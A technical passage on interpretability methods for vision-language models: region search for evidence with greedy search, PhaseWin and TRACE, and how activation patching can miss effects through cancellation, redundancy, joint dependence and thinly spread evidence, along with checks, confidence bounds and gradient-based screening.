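The first round of greedy search tries $n$ regions, the next $n - 1$, and so on, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$ scores, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Each score takes two passes, one with only the set visible and one with only the set masked, so the full ranking takes 4,160 passes. This is slightly more than it takes to patch each of 4,096 image tokens separately at one layer. Greedy search is more practical once a quadtree search has narrowed the image to a few regions. Ranking ten would take 110 passes.

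*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by scoring most regions less often. At the start of each phase, it scores every remaining region, accepts the best one and sorts the others by how much each would have improved the score. Suppose the best region adds 0.40, three others would add 0.35, 0.10 and 0.001, and the thresholds are 50% and 1% of the best gain. PhaseWin would recheck the second region immediately, because it may add little once the first is in the set. It would leave the third for the next phase and drop the fourth. The phase ends when the gains become too small compared with the best ones, and the next phase scores all the remaining regions again.

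The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of regions, as long as dividing the image more finely doesn't increase the number of separate pieces of evidence. Gu and colleagues compared PhaseWin with greedy search on image classifiers, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, and two models that locate objects named in text, Grounding DINO and Florence-2. All the experiments used pixel masking.

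| Task and model | Passes: greedy | PhaseWin | Saving | Insertion: greedy | PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1,736 | 872 | 2.0× | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 4,169 | 1,413 | 3.0× | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2,932 | 1,402 | 2.1× | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Detection, Grounding DINO, 50 regions | 2,549 | 537 | 4.7× | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Detection, Grounding DINO, 100 regions | 10,100 | 2,853 | 3.5× | 0.55 | 0.51 |
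| Detection, Florence-2, 50 regions | 2,548 | 2,184 | 1.2× | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Gu and colleagues summarise the savings as about 1.9 times for classification, 2.8 times for captioning, and 3.2 to 29 times for detecting and locating objects with Grounding DINO. The captioning figure doesn't match their detailed results for either Qwen model. The 29-fold saving comes from comparing PhaseWin on 50 regions with greedy search on 100, and the insertion score fell from 0.116 to 0.079. When both methods used the same number of regions, the savings with Grounding DINO ranged from 3.0 to 6.7 times.

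On captions, PhaseWin also beat RISE, which scored 0.55 to 0.56 on insertion with 5,000 passes. PhaseWin was less reliable in classification, where about 13% of images had unstable rankings, meaning a region's early score poorly predicted its later contribution. Without those images, PhaseWin's results were within 2% of greedy search's.

### Starting from a good set

Greedy search can make a poor first choice because it evaluates only one addition at a time. Suppose region A alone gives the answer a probability of 0.5, while B and C each give 0.3. Together B and C give 0.9, but A with either of them gives only 0.6. A greedy search for sufficient regions starts with A, so it ends up with a pair that gives 0.6 instead of 0.9.

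Earlier work often justified greedy search by analogy with submodular functions, for which each addition helps less as the set grows. If such a function also never decreases, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. The *PhaseWin* paper proves that a score combining sufficiency and necessity can't be submodular unless it is additive. This follows from a symmetry in the score. If adding two regions together to one set gains less than the sum of their separate gains, adding them to the set of all the remaining regions gains more than the sum. Greedy search may still work well on this score, but without the 63% guarantee.

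*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find a better starting set. CoPAIR merges the superpixels into larger groups, tests each group, and then tests pairs of the most promising ones. TRACE scores a batch of random subsets of a fixed size $k$, keeps the best, makes their regions more likely to appear in the next batch, and repeats. Greedy search or PhaseWin can then rank the remaining regions.

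Starting greedy search with TRACE raised the insertion score for CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.843 to 0.868 on correctly classified images and used fewer passes in total. For CLIP RN101, CoPAIR was better, raising the score from 0.668 to 0.704 and cutting the passes from 4,080 to 3,390. However, starting with TRACE worsened the deletion score for RN101 from 0.046 to 0.072, probably because TRACE searched only for sufficient sets, and a sufficient set may not be necessary.

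The gains were much smaller in vision-language models. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, TRACE raised greedy search's insertion score from 0.931 to 0.935 in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and from 0.915 to 0.917 in LLaVA-1.5.

TRACE was more useful for correcting wrong answers on RePOPE, a relabelled version of the benchmark. A single mask chosen by TRACE corrected 255 of 270 errors in Qwen (94%) and 288 of 300 in LLaVA (96%). LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ corrected only 68 to 73%, even though they could try a series of masks for each image. But TRACE searches many combinations of regions for one that makes the correct answer likely, so its success shows that such a combination usually exists, not that the masked regions caused the error. Random masks of the same size would be a useful control, since a model shown only a few regions may answer "no" about almost any object.

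### An effect for each token or a sufficient set

Subsampling estimates each token's average effect on the output across many combinations of other patched tokens. Greedy search can stop as soon as it finds a set that produces the answer. The table compares the two methods on the simple cases above, using $p = 1/2$ for subsampling.

| Evidence in the image | Estimates from random subsets | Regions in a small sufficient set |
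|---|---|---|
| A cup and a plate, both needed | −0.5 each | Both |
| Two identical signs, either enough | −0.5 each | One of the signs |
| One region for the answer, one equally against it | −2.0 and +2.0 | Only the region for the answer |

A region outside the greedy set may therefore be just as informative as one inside it. If the score measures only sufficiency, the second sign may rank near the bottom of a full greedy ranking, because it adds nothing once the first is visible. EAGLE's score would rank it higher, because the answer becomes unlikely only when both signs are masked. A researcher can exclude the greedy set and search again to check for other evidence.

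A region's gain in greedy search also depends on when the search added it, so the gain isn't an estimate of the region's own effect. Patching particular regions individually and in random combinations is better for comparing their effects. Greedy search is more direct for finding a small part of the image that is enough for the answer, but a result from masked pixels needs confirming with patched activations before it can support a claim about the model's image tokens.

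## Effects that a group measurement hides

Very different arrangements of evidence can produce the same group effect. Suppose noising a 10-by-10 block of image tokens lowers the logit difference by 1.0. The table shows five kinds of block with this effect, along with the effect of noising each quarter of the block separately.

| What the block contains | Effects of the four quarters | Sum |
|---|---|---|
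| One token with an effect of −1.0 | −1.0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.0 |
| 100 tokens with an effect of −0.01 each | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | −1.0 |
| One token with −3.0 and one with +2.0, in different quarters | −3.0, +2.0, 0, 0 | −1.0 |
| Two copies of the evidence in different quarters, either one enough | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two pieces of evidence in different quarters, both necessary | −1.0, −1.0, 0, 0 | −2.0 |

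In the last two rows, the quarters' effects don't add up to the block's effect, so the quarters interact. The first three rows are additive, so a test for interactions can't tell them apart, but a search can still distinguish them once it splits the block. The bigger danger is a block that contains important tokens but has a group effect near zero, because the search discards it without splitting it.

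### Cancellation between tokens

Suppose the question is whether a bowl holds more red apples or green ones, and the counterfactual image recolours several apples. In one block, a red apple has turned green and a green apple has turned red. Noising the first apple alone changes the logit difference by −2.0, and noising the second alone changes it by +2.0. These effects cancel when the whole block is noised, so the search prunes the block and misses two of the strongest effects in the image.

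If a block border separated the apples, one block would have an effect of −2.0 and the other +2.0. A search that ignores the sign would keep both. Whether the search finds the apples therefore depends on where the grid lines fall.

The effects don't have to cancel exactly. Values of −2.0 and +1.8 leave −0.2, which a threshold of 0.25 would discard.

Direct evidence of cancellation between image tokens is scarce, but opposing effects do occur inside vision-language models. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used activation patching to test attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They took 50 photographs and copies with the object erased, then transferred one head's activations at a time from the run with the object to the run without it. They measured how much of the gap between the two runs each head closed:

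$$MF = \frac{P_{\text{erased}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{erased}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $P$ is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. A score of 1 means the head closes the whole gap, and a negative score means it makes the correct answer less likely. Many heads had negative scores, especially in InternVL3.5. Patching a group of heads together could let the positive and negative effects offset each other.

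Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that the negative heads carry evidence against the answer, or that their activations from one image don't fit the other image. If the second explanation is right, some of the negative effects are artefacts of patching. The experiment tested heads, not image tokens, so it doesn't show how often cancellation would mislead a search over regions.

### Cancellation between paths

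One component can also have opposing effects through different paths. It can affect the output directly, and indirectly by changing what later layers compute. If the direct effect is −1.0 and the indirect effect is +0.9, patching the component gives a total effect of −0.1.

That total is correct but hard to estimate from gradients. If the gradient method overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −1.0 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the true total. A researcher who patches only the components with the highest estimates would probably never test this one.

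Kramár and colleagues found evidence of this cancellation in Pythia-12B, a text-only language model, on a prompt that gives a city and asks for its country. They examined three neurons whose effects the gradient method had badly underestimated and a modified version recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means the indirect effect cancelled more than nine tenths of the direct effect.

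The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths. Image tokens also have only indirect effects, because only the last token connects directly to the answer. An image token might support the answer through the last token's attention to the image while opposing it through the question's tokens. Patching would still measure the correct total effect, but a gradient estimate used to choose regions for testing could be far too low.

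Even a correct total effect can be misleading about whether the model normally uses a component. Kramár and colleagues note that later components sometimes change their behaviour to compensate for a patched one. Patching a region may therefore have a small total effect even though the model relied on that region in the original run.

### Cancellation between images

Averaging over image pairs can hide effects that are clear in each pair. If noising the background changes the logit difference by −2.0 in half the pairs and +2.0 in the other half, the average is zero. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio. For effects $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ of the same component on different pairs, it is

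$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_j E_j\right|}{\sum_j |E_j|}$$

The ratio is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. Effects of −3, −1 and +2 give 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Kramár and colleagues report that such cancellation was frequent in their text experiments, so they averaged the absolute values of the effects.

A similar pattern appears when Schaumlöffel and colleagues ablate an object's tokens in InternVL3.5's high-resolution tiles but leave the thumbnail intact. Performance in locating objects falls by 9.7 points on average, but it falls by 54.3% for small objects and can improve by 6.5% for large ones. From the average alone, the tiles seem to be a minor help, although they are essential for some objects and slightly harmful for others.

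Averaging the sizes of effects avoids this cancellation but no longer distinguishes regions that support the answer from regions that oppose it. Random variation also no longer averages out, so a region whose effect is randomly −0.05 or +0.05 keeps an average size of 0.05 however many pairs the researcher tests. Neither kind of average reveals a rare effect. A region with an effect of −2.0 on one pair in 100 and none on the others has an average size of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues saw something similar in components that responded only to one particular name.

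Cancellation between images affects a search only if its pruning rule uses averages, so searching each pair separately avoids it.

### Redundancy

Suppose a shop's name appears on its awning and its window, and the model can read it from either. In the counterfactual image, both surfaces are blank. If losing the name entirely is scored as an effect of −1, noising either surface alone has an effect of 0 and noising both has an effect of −1.

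On a grid of 64 by 64 tokens, a quadtree search might start with 16 blocks, one containing the awning and another containing the window. Every block has an effect of zero, so a search with a fixed threshold stops after 17 passes and returns nothing.

If both signs lie in the same starting block but in different quarters, the block has an effect of −1 and each of its four quarters has none. The search stops there and returns the whole block of 256 tokens. This result is correct but coarse, because the signs may cover only a dozen tokens.

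The choice of counterfactual can also affect whether patching one region at a time detects redundant evidence. Suppose two signs in an image show the same shop name. If the counterfactual leaves both signs blank, patching either one alone may have little effect because the other still shows the name. If both signs show a different shop's name instead, patching one gives the model two conflicting names. The logit difference might then fall by about half, and a search over single regions would find both signs.

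The problem comes from testing each region only when all the others are present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion, which masks one part of an image at a time, as measuring that part's contribution to the full image and ignoring every other combination. The window contributes nothing when the awning is present, but it would contribute a great deal if the awning were absent.

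In documents, redundancy can make single-region tests fail very often. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) masks regions of long visual documents and asks questions about facts that may appear in several places. One test masks only the region annotated as the source of the answer, and another masks every copy of the fact. The measure of redundancy is

$$\Delta_{\text{red}} = P(\text{correct with source masked, wrong with all copies masked} \mid \text{correct with nothing masked})$$

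For 41 to 56% of the items, masking only the annotated region left the answer unchanged, but masking every copy of the value changed it. Random masks of the same area changed only 3.7 to 10.1% of answers, so lost page area doesn't explain the result. Redundancy may be even higher, because some answers stayed the same after every known copy was covered when a logo or figure still showed the value.

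This is strong evidence that single-region masking can miss repeated facts. But documents probably repeat names and figures more often than photographs do, and the experiments changed the input instead of patching activations. Evidence that appears only once in an image can also become redundant inside a model, because attention may copy it from one token to another.

### Joint dependence

Denoising has the opposite weakness and can miss regions that the model needs together. If the task is to determine whether a cup is to the left of a plate, and the counterfactual image shows an empty table, restoring either object alone doesn't help. If the two objects lie in different blocks, a denoising search discards both. If they lie in different quarters of the same block, the search can't narrow the result beyond that block.

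The table shows the earlier toy circuit applied to a search in which two regions together provide all the evidence. Noising effects range from 0 to −1, and denoising effects from 0 to +1.

| | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | 0 each, −1 together: search misses both | +1 each, +1 together: search finds both |
| The answer needs both regions | −1 each, −1 together: search finds both | 0 each, +1 together: search misses both |

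The interaction is −1 throughout the first row and +1 throughout the second, so its sign doesn't depend on the direction of patching. If regions $A$ and $B$ contain everything that differs between the two images' tokens at the patched layer, both directions use the same four runs. Replacing $A$ in the clean run gives the same state as restoring $B$ in the counterfactual run. Let $f_{AB}$ be the output with clean activations in both regions, $f_A$ and $f_B$ the outputs with clean activations in only one, and $f_0$ the output with neither. The interaction in both directions is

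$$\Delta = f_{AB} - f_A - f_B + f_0$$

If the images also differ elsewhere, the two directions test the regions in different surroundings, and the interactions may differ.

Testing with both noising and denoising still misses some cases. Suppose the clean image shows three birds, the counterfactual image shows none, and the question is whether there is more than one bird. Noising one bird leaves two, so the answer remains "yes". Denoising one bird restores only that one, so the answer remains "no". No single bird has an effect in either direction, even though the three together determine the answer. The same can happen whenever the model needs more than one piece of the evidence but not all of it.

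Danese and colleagues tested the lower-left case of the table in an image classifier by masking pixels, which, like noising, removes evidence. They built an artificial classifier that took the lowest score among up to 16 targets as its output, so every target was necessary. With 16 targets, their quadtree search found 98.8% of them in 591 passes. This shows that a search by removal can handle joint dependence well, although the classifier was much simpler than a trained vision-language model. In a search by denoising, restoring only one of the 16 targets would have had no effect.

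There is also evidence of the denoising problem in trained models. In the shape-counting transformer discussed earlier, restoring only some of the missing squares never restored the full count. Izadi and colleagues argue that a single patch inserted into a blank image can't have the same role as it does in the complete photograph. They still chose denoising for their classifiers because removing a patch understates its importance when other patches hold similar evidence. Their method, CAAP, reduces the denoising problem but can't supply a second object elsewhere in the image.

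### Thinly spread evidence

Evidence can also consist of many small effects that add up. Suppose the question is whether a photograph shows fog, and 100 tokens in a 10 by 10 block each have an effect of −0.01. With a threshold of 0.1, the block and its quarters pass but no smaller piece does, so the search returns the quarters.

In this case, the group measurement detects an effect that a sweep over single tokens would miss, because none of the 100 tokens comes near the threshold. But it hides that no single token is decisive. A researcher who sees a group effect of −1.0 might keep looking for the one token responsible, or present one as the model's "most important token" based on differences too small to matter.

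A search can fail if the same 100 tokens are scattered across the image. If they are spread evenly over 16 starting blocks, each block has an effect of about −0.06. The search discards all 16 blocks, although replacing the whole image would change the logit difference by −1.0.

The effect of removing a single pixel can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) ranks pixels in two ways, by the effect of removing each one separately and by Integrated Gradients, then removes the highest-ranked pixels in order. Once about 20 or more pixels were removed, following the Integrated Gradients ranking changed the output more than following the single-pixel ranking. The paper suggests that several white pixels in the centre of the image each had little effect alone, but that removing several together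 lowered the score.

That pattern fits thin spread, but redundancy could produce it too. The same paper defines a property called sensitivity-$n$ that helps to separate them. A set of scores $R_i$ has this property if, for every group $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = \text{change in output when all of } S \text{ is removed}$$

If each token's score is its effect when patched alone, the 100 foggy tokens satisfy this for groups of any size, because their effects add up. The two shop signs satisfy it for $n = 1$ but not for $n = 2$, because each has an effect of zero alone, while patching both has an effect of −1.

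Danese and colleagues also tested an artificial classifier whose score was the sum of the targets' contributions. In scenes 1,024 pixels wide, the average number of passes rose from 178 with one target to 585 with 16, and the search still found at least 95% of the targets. The relative threshold probably helped, because a fixed threshold suited to one strong target might have discarded all 16 weaker targets. But these targets were compact patterns with equal effects, which are much easier to isolate than diffuse evidence such as fog.

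### Two views of one object in InternVL3.5

In InternVL3.5, each object appears in both the thumbnail and the tiles, which allows a test of redundancy inside a vision-language model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated their ablation of the object's tokens, but in only one view at a time. The table gives success rates in percent and changes in percentage points.

| Object tokens replaced | Locate: score | Change | Name: score | Change |
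|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | | 83.3 | |
| Thumbnail only | 36.2 | −36.4 | 73.8 | −9.5 |
| Tiles only | 62.9 | −9.7 | 76.7 | −6.6 |
| Both views | 11.3 | −61.4 | 33.2 | −50.1 |
| Sum of the two single changes | | −46.1 | | −16.1 |
| Interaction | | −15.3 | | −34.0 |

For naming, patching one view at a time would suggest that the object's tokens hardly matter, since the two single-view effects together account for less than a third of the joint effect. For locating, they account for three quarters, mainly because patching the thumbnail alone has a large effect.

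These results indicate redundancy between the two views, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues say they show "strong synergy rather than redundancy". They reason that each view can compensate for moderate damage to the other, but that neither can do so when both are damaged, which is a description of redundancy. If the model needed both views, removing either would do about as much damage as removing both, and the interaction would be positive. Here it is negative for both tasks.

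The naming figures also give a minimum for how often the views are redundant, assuming that ablation never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Removing both views made the model fail on 50.1% of the objects. Removing only one made it fail on 9.5% for one view and 6.6% for the other, or at most 16.1% of the objects in total. The model could therefore name at least 34.0% of the objects with either view removed, but not with both removed. If some objects needed both views, the redundant share would be higher, up to 40.6%.

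The same calculation for locating would give at least 15.3%, but this figure is less reliable. Removing the tile tokens improved the results for some large objects, so the assumption doesn't hold there.

Small objects are an exception. For locating them, Schaumlöffel and colleagues report losses of 64.8% without the thumbnail tokens and 54.3% without the tile tokens. These add up to 119.1%, but removing both views can't cause a loss of more than 100%, so the interaction must be positive, by at least 19.1 points on this scale. The model therefore needed both views to locate many small objects, and "synergy" is a reasonable description.

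The small-object group probably contains few objects. An object counts as small if its bounding box has an area of less than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), but the study excluded objects that covered less than 0.4% of the image. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, that limit is 1,229 pixels, so small objects could come only from smaller photographs.

"Complementary", a word Schaumlöffel and colleagues also use, describes the results better. The thumbnail contributes more to locating objects, and the tiles contribute more when objects are small, but each view often contains enough information to name the object. The same two views can be redundant for one task or object and jointly necessary for another, so a single average can't show which description is correct.

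A search that treats the thumbnail and each tile as separate areas will often discard both copies of an object. Patching the matching areas of both views together avoids this failure.

### Masks with the wrong shape

Redundancy and joint dependence can also hide effects within a single object when the mask leaves out part of the evidence. Noising may understate the effect because the model can still recognise the object from the tokens outside the mask, and denoising may understate it because the restored tokens are too few for the model to recognise the object.

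A second copy of the image can hide even this error. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues widened the mask by one token in InternVL3.5's tiles alone, the loss in locating barely changed, from 9.7 to 9.4 points. Widening it in both the tiles and the thumbnail increased the loss from 61.4 to 68.9 points. In the tiles-only test, the thumbnail compensated for the loss of the neighbouring tokens, so a researcher who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that those tokens held no useful information.

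Blocks in a quadtree search rarely match an object's outline, and this can distort the map. Ablating only an object's interior had little effect in InternVL3.5, so the search may find an effect for blocks that cross a large object's edge but almost none for blocks wholly inside it. The map would then show the object's outline but not its interior.

Including too much context causes a different error. Suppose a model is asked whether an image contains a keyboard, and the keyboard mask also covers part of a computer mouse. If the keyboard's tokens have an effect of −0.6 and the mouse's tokens have an effect of −0.5, the group effect is −1.1, assuming the effects add, and the researcher may credit all of it to the keyboard. If the mouse's tokens instead have an effect of +0.4, the group effect is only −0.2, and the keyboard seems much less important than it is.

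Neither error has a standard correction, because the evidence has no fixed boundary inside the model. The right boundary also depends on the task. When the task is to locate an object, the tokens just outside it may matter because they show where it ends.

### When the group effect is the right quantity

A group effect can be the quantity of interest itself, rather than an estimate of its members' effects. If the question is whether a model's answer depends on the dog in a photograph, replacing all the dog's tokens together is a more direct test than adding up hundreds of single-token effects. Those effects might all be close to zero because the head, body and tail each provide enough evidence, in which case the interaction between tokens is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

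The same applies when effects cancel. In the bowl of apples, swapping the colours of one red and one green apple leaves the number of each colour unchanged. A group effect of zero correctly shows that the swap as a whole does not change the answer, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the two apples.

This is a good argument for object masks, provided the mask covers the whole object and every view of it. But noising tests whether the answer would change without an object, which is different from whether the model used it. If two signs show the same name, the answer doesn't depend on either one alone, so an effect of zero for each is correct, even though the model may have read one or both.

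The defence doesn't extend to pruning in a coarse-to-fine search. The blocks in such a search are usually arbitrary squares, such as 8 by 8 squares, whose effects are of little interest in themselves. The search uses a block's effect to decide whether to test anything inside it, and cancellation and redundancy can make that decision wrong.

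## Checks for missed effects and the division of a compute budget

A few extra forward passes can show whether a region search has discarded something important. No single check covers all of cancellation, redundancy, joint dependence and thinly spread evidence, so a researcher needs several. The compute figures in the table are for one pair of images and one layer on a grid of 64 by 64 tokens, where the search starts with 16 blocks and splits at most three regions per round. The last row uses smaller images.

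| Check | Extra passes | Can reveal | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything outside the selected region | 1 | Missed evidence, including thinly spread evidence | Opposing effects that cancel outside the region |
| Repeat the search in the other direction | Up to 64 | Redundancy or joint dependence | Cases where the model needs some of the evidence but not all |
| Compare a region's effect with the sum of its parts | 0 | Interactions between the parts | Cancellation, which is additive |
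| Shift the blocks by half their width | 25 | Cancellation that depends on the grid lines | Distant copies of the evidence |
| Split pruned regions chosen at random | 4 each | Cancellation inside those regions | Anything in the other pruned regions |
| Patch random groups of equal size | 19 | An effect due only to the number of tokens replaced | Whether spread evidence or general disturbance is the cause |
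| Sweep every token of a small image | 258 | Strong single tokens that the search missed | Redundant copies |

### Testing the selected region

Patching the complement means replacing every image token outside the selected region. It is most useful alongside separate tests of the region and the whole image. Suppose noising the whole image changes the logit difference by −4.0 and noising the selected region changes it by −2.5. If noising the complement changes it by −1.5, the effects add up, and the search has missed evidence that contributes 1.5 logits. If noising the complement has no effect, the missing 1.5 comes from an interaction. The rest of the image matters only when the selected region is also noised, which suggests that it holds a backup copy of the evidence.

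At the input to the first language-model layer, noising the complement and denoising the region produce the same state, so one pass is enough for both tests. At later layers the two states differ, because the question tokens already contain information from whichever run receives the patch.

A full search in the other direction takes more compute, but denoising can find redundant regions that a noising search pruned, and noising can find jointly necessary regions that a denoising search pruned. Repeating only the 16 starting blocks first takes less. Searches in both directions miss the three birds from the earlier example.

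Comparing the selected region with random groups of the same number of tokens tests whether its effect is larger than its size alone would explain. If the region has a larger effect than all 19 random groups, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. Some of the groups should have the same shape as the region but be placed elsewhere in the image.

### Testing the splits

Comparing a region's effect with the sum of its parts' effects requires no measurements beyond the search's own. Suppose a block has an effect of −1.0 and its quarters have effects of −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0, which sum to −0.3. The gap of −0.7 points to redundancy between the quarters, so the search should keep the whole block in its results. A gap near zero is weaker evidence that the quarters don't interact, because positive and negative interactions can offset each other.

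The same comparison can cover the whole image. If $\Delta$ is the gap at each split, counting the division into starting blocks as the first split, then

$$E(\text{image}) = \sum_{\text{final regions}} E(R) + \sum_{\text{splits}} \Delta$$

Because the final regions include the pruned ones, we can see how much of the total effect lies in regions the search never split and how much comes from interactions.

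Shifting the grid can reveal opposing effects within a block only if a new border falls between them. If two tokens are four columns apart in the same row, only four of the 16 possible horizontal shifts put them in different 16-token-wide blocks. Shifting by half a block takes 25 passes because it leaves narrow blocks at the edges.

ReX, the pixel-masking method for image classifiers by Chockler and colleagues, also starts again with a new random partition when all four regions have equal responsibility, which can happen when the evidence lies exactly where the regions meet. This rule would be sensible for image tokens too, although the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of partitions.

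Splitting a random sample of pruned regions gives a direct estimate of how often pruning fails, but a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. If the search pruned 13 starting blocks and one of them contains a strong cancellation, splitting three randomly chosen blocks into quarters takes 12 passes and has a 23% chance of including that block. Even then, the test may still miss the cancellation if the opposing tokens lie in the same quarter.

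### A full sweep as ground truth

A full sweep is feasible on small images. Qwen2.5-VL turns a 448 by 448 pixel image into 256 tokens, so patching each one separately takes 258 passes, including the clean and counterfactual runs, and four pairs take 1,032. The researcher can run the region search on the same pairs and count how many of the sweep's strongest tokens it finds.

The count will probably overstate how well the search works on larger images, where each block contains more background tokens that can mask the effect of an important one. A sweep also measures zero effect for each of two redundant signs, so a search that misses both appears to have made no mistake. Patching all 120 pairs of the 16 starting blocks would reveal this redundancy if the signs are in different blocks.

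### A confidence bound on the largest missed effect

Kramár and colleagues use random subsets to put an upper limit on the effects that a ranking has missed. They set aside the components with the highest gradient estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. Applied to image tokens, the test works as follows:

1. For each unselected token $i$, calculate the subsampling estimate $\hat{E}(i)$ described earlier. Record the standard deviation $s$ of the effects and the number of subsets $n$, separately for subsets with and without the token.
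2. Choose a threshold $\theta$ and test the hypothesis that the token's true effect is at least $\theta$ in size.
3. Take the largest p-value among all the unselected tokens.
4. Repeat with different thresholds. The smallest $\theta$ for which the largest p-value is below 0.05 is the 95% upper confidence bound.

Step 2 uses Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that the two sets of effects vary equally:

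$$t_i = \frac{\theta - |\hat{E}(i)|}{\sqrt{s_{i+}^2/n_{i+} + s_{i-}^2/n_{i-}}}$$

The plus and minus signs mark subsets with and without the token. The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this large if the true effect were exactly $\theta$. For a token with an estimate of −0.10 and a standard error of 0.05, a threshold of 0.15 gives $t = 1$ and a p-value of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.20 gives $t = 2$ and a p-value of about 0.02. The lowest threshold this token allows is about 0.18.

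The null hypothesis here is that a large effect was missed, not the usual one that there is no effect, so the test needs evidence to rule out a missed effect. It needs no correction for the number of tokens because the bound can be too low only if the test wrongly clears the token with the largest effect. The chance of that is at most 5% if the assumptions hold.

Two details of the published algorithm need correcting. The appendix describes a search for the largest threshold with a small enough p-value, but any threshold above a qualifying one also qualifies, so the target should be the smallest, as in the main text. The pseudocode for the standard deviation subtracts the squared mean only once instead of once per subset, which overstates the spread when the mean isn't zero.

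In text-only Pythia models, Kramár and colleagues set aside the top 1,024 components. For one prompt pair, the bound located the largest missed effect fairly early. For a set of prompts with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as they tested more subsets. Computing it for this set took far fewer passes than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

The test relies on near-additivity, the assumption a researcher may want to check. It requires unbiased estimates and roughly normal subset effects. Kramár and colleagues inspected the distributions and found them acceptable, but suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the measured subsets, as more reliable. A bootstrap still can't remove the bias caused by interactions.

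Joint dependence can make the bound badly wrong. Suppose the answer needs all five objects, so noising any one has an effect of −1. If each object has a 1/2 probability of being in a noised subset, the other four are all intact in only one subset in 16, and the average estimate for each object is −0.06. The bound could fall to 0.2 even though all five effects are −1. With a probability of 0.1, the average estimate would be −0.66. When two signs are redundant, their single effects are zero, so the bound can be correct without measuring the effect of losing both.

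The bound is therefore best at ruling out tokens with strong, roughly additive effects. Running the subsets at the two inclusion probabilities described earlier helps test whether effects are additive. Kramár and colleagues found that probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 worked better than larger ones for ranking components. But with only 128 subsets, each token would appear in about one to four of them, too few for a reliable t-test. With a small budget, it is better to test blocks of tokens at a higher probability.

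### Gradient screening

A gradient can suggest where to search before the researcher spends many passes. The estimate for token $i$ multiplies the change in its activation by the sensitivity of the output to that activation:

$$\hat{G}(i) = \big(h_i(x') - h_i(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial h_i}$$

The researcher ranks tokens by the size of $\hat{G}(i)$ and patches those at the top. Underestimating a token's effect is a bigger problem than overestimating it, because an underestimated token may never be tested, while patching an overestimated one reveals the mistake in one pass.

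Adding the token estimates gives an estimate for any region without further passes. Because the result is a sum, it can't reveal interactions between tokens, but the token estimates can suggest where positive and negative effects cancel. If the estimates in a pruned block include positive values totalling +2.1 and negative values totalling −2.2, the block is a much better candidate for splitting than one chosen at random. Splitting a few randomly chosen blocks is still worthwhile, because it can catch errors that the gradient shares with the search.

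Gradients can miss large effects when attention is saturated, meaning that a token receives almost all or almost none of it. A small change then has little influence, although replacing the token could redirect attention completely. Kramár and colleagues fix this for queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention, by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

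Language models repeatedly rescale activations to a standard size, and a gradient may predict this step poorly when a token's whole activation is replaced with a vector pointing in a very different direction. One remedy is to treat the scaling factor as fixed. In a simplified calculation by Kramár and colleagues, this generally helped when the angle between the old and new vectors was more than 60 degrees, but often hurt when the vectors were close in direction. Kramár and colleagues didn't test it in a full model.

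The direction of patching may also matter. On one text task, the gradient ranking agreed noticeably less with denoising than with noising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. Noising is therefore the safer choice for a first screen, followed by some denoising tests.

### Flagging and correcting gradient estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a way to identify unreliable gradient estimates and improve them. They use the second derivative, which measures how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate and the reliability score are

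$$\hat{E}(i) = \hat{G}(i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad R_i = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{G}(i)|}$$

If the gradient estimate is −0.2 and the correction is −0.3, the corrected estimate is −0.5 and the score is 1.5. A high score means the correction is large compared with the original estimate. When the activation changes a lot, the method can divide the change into several steps and recalculate the derivatives at each one.

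Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, all using text-only language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must identify which of two people receives something.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
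|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

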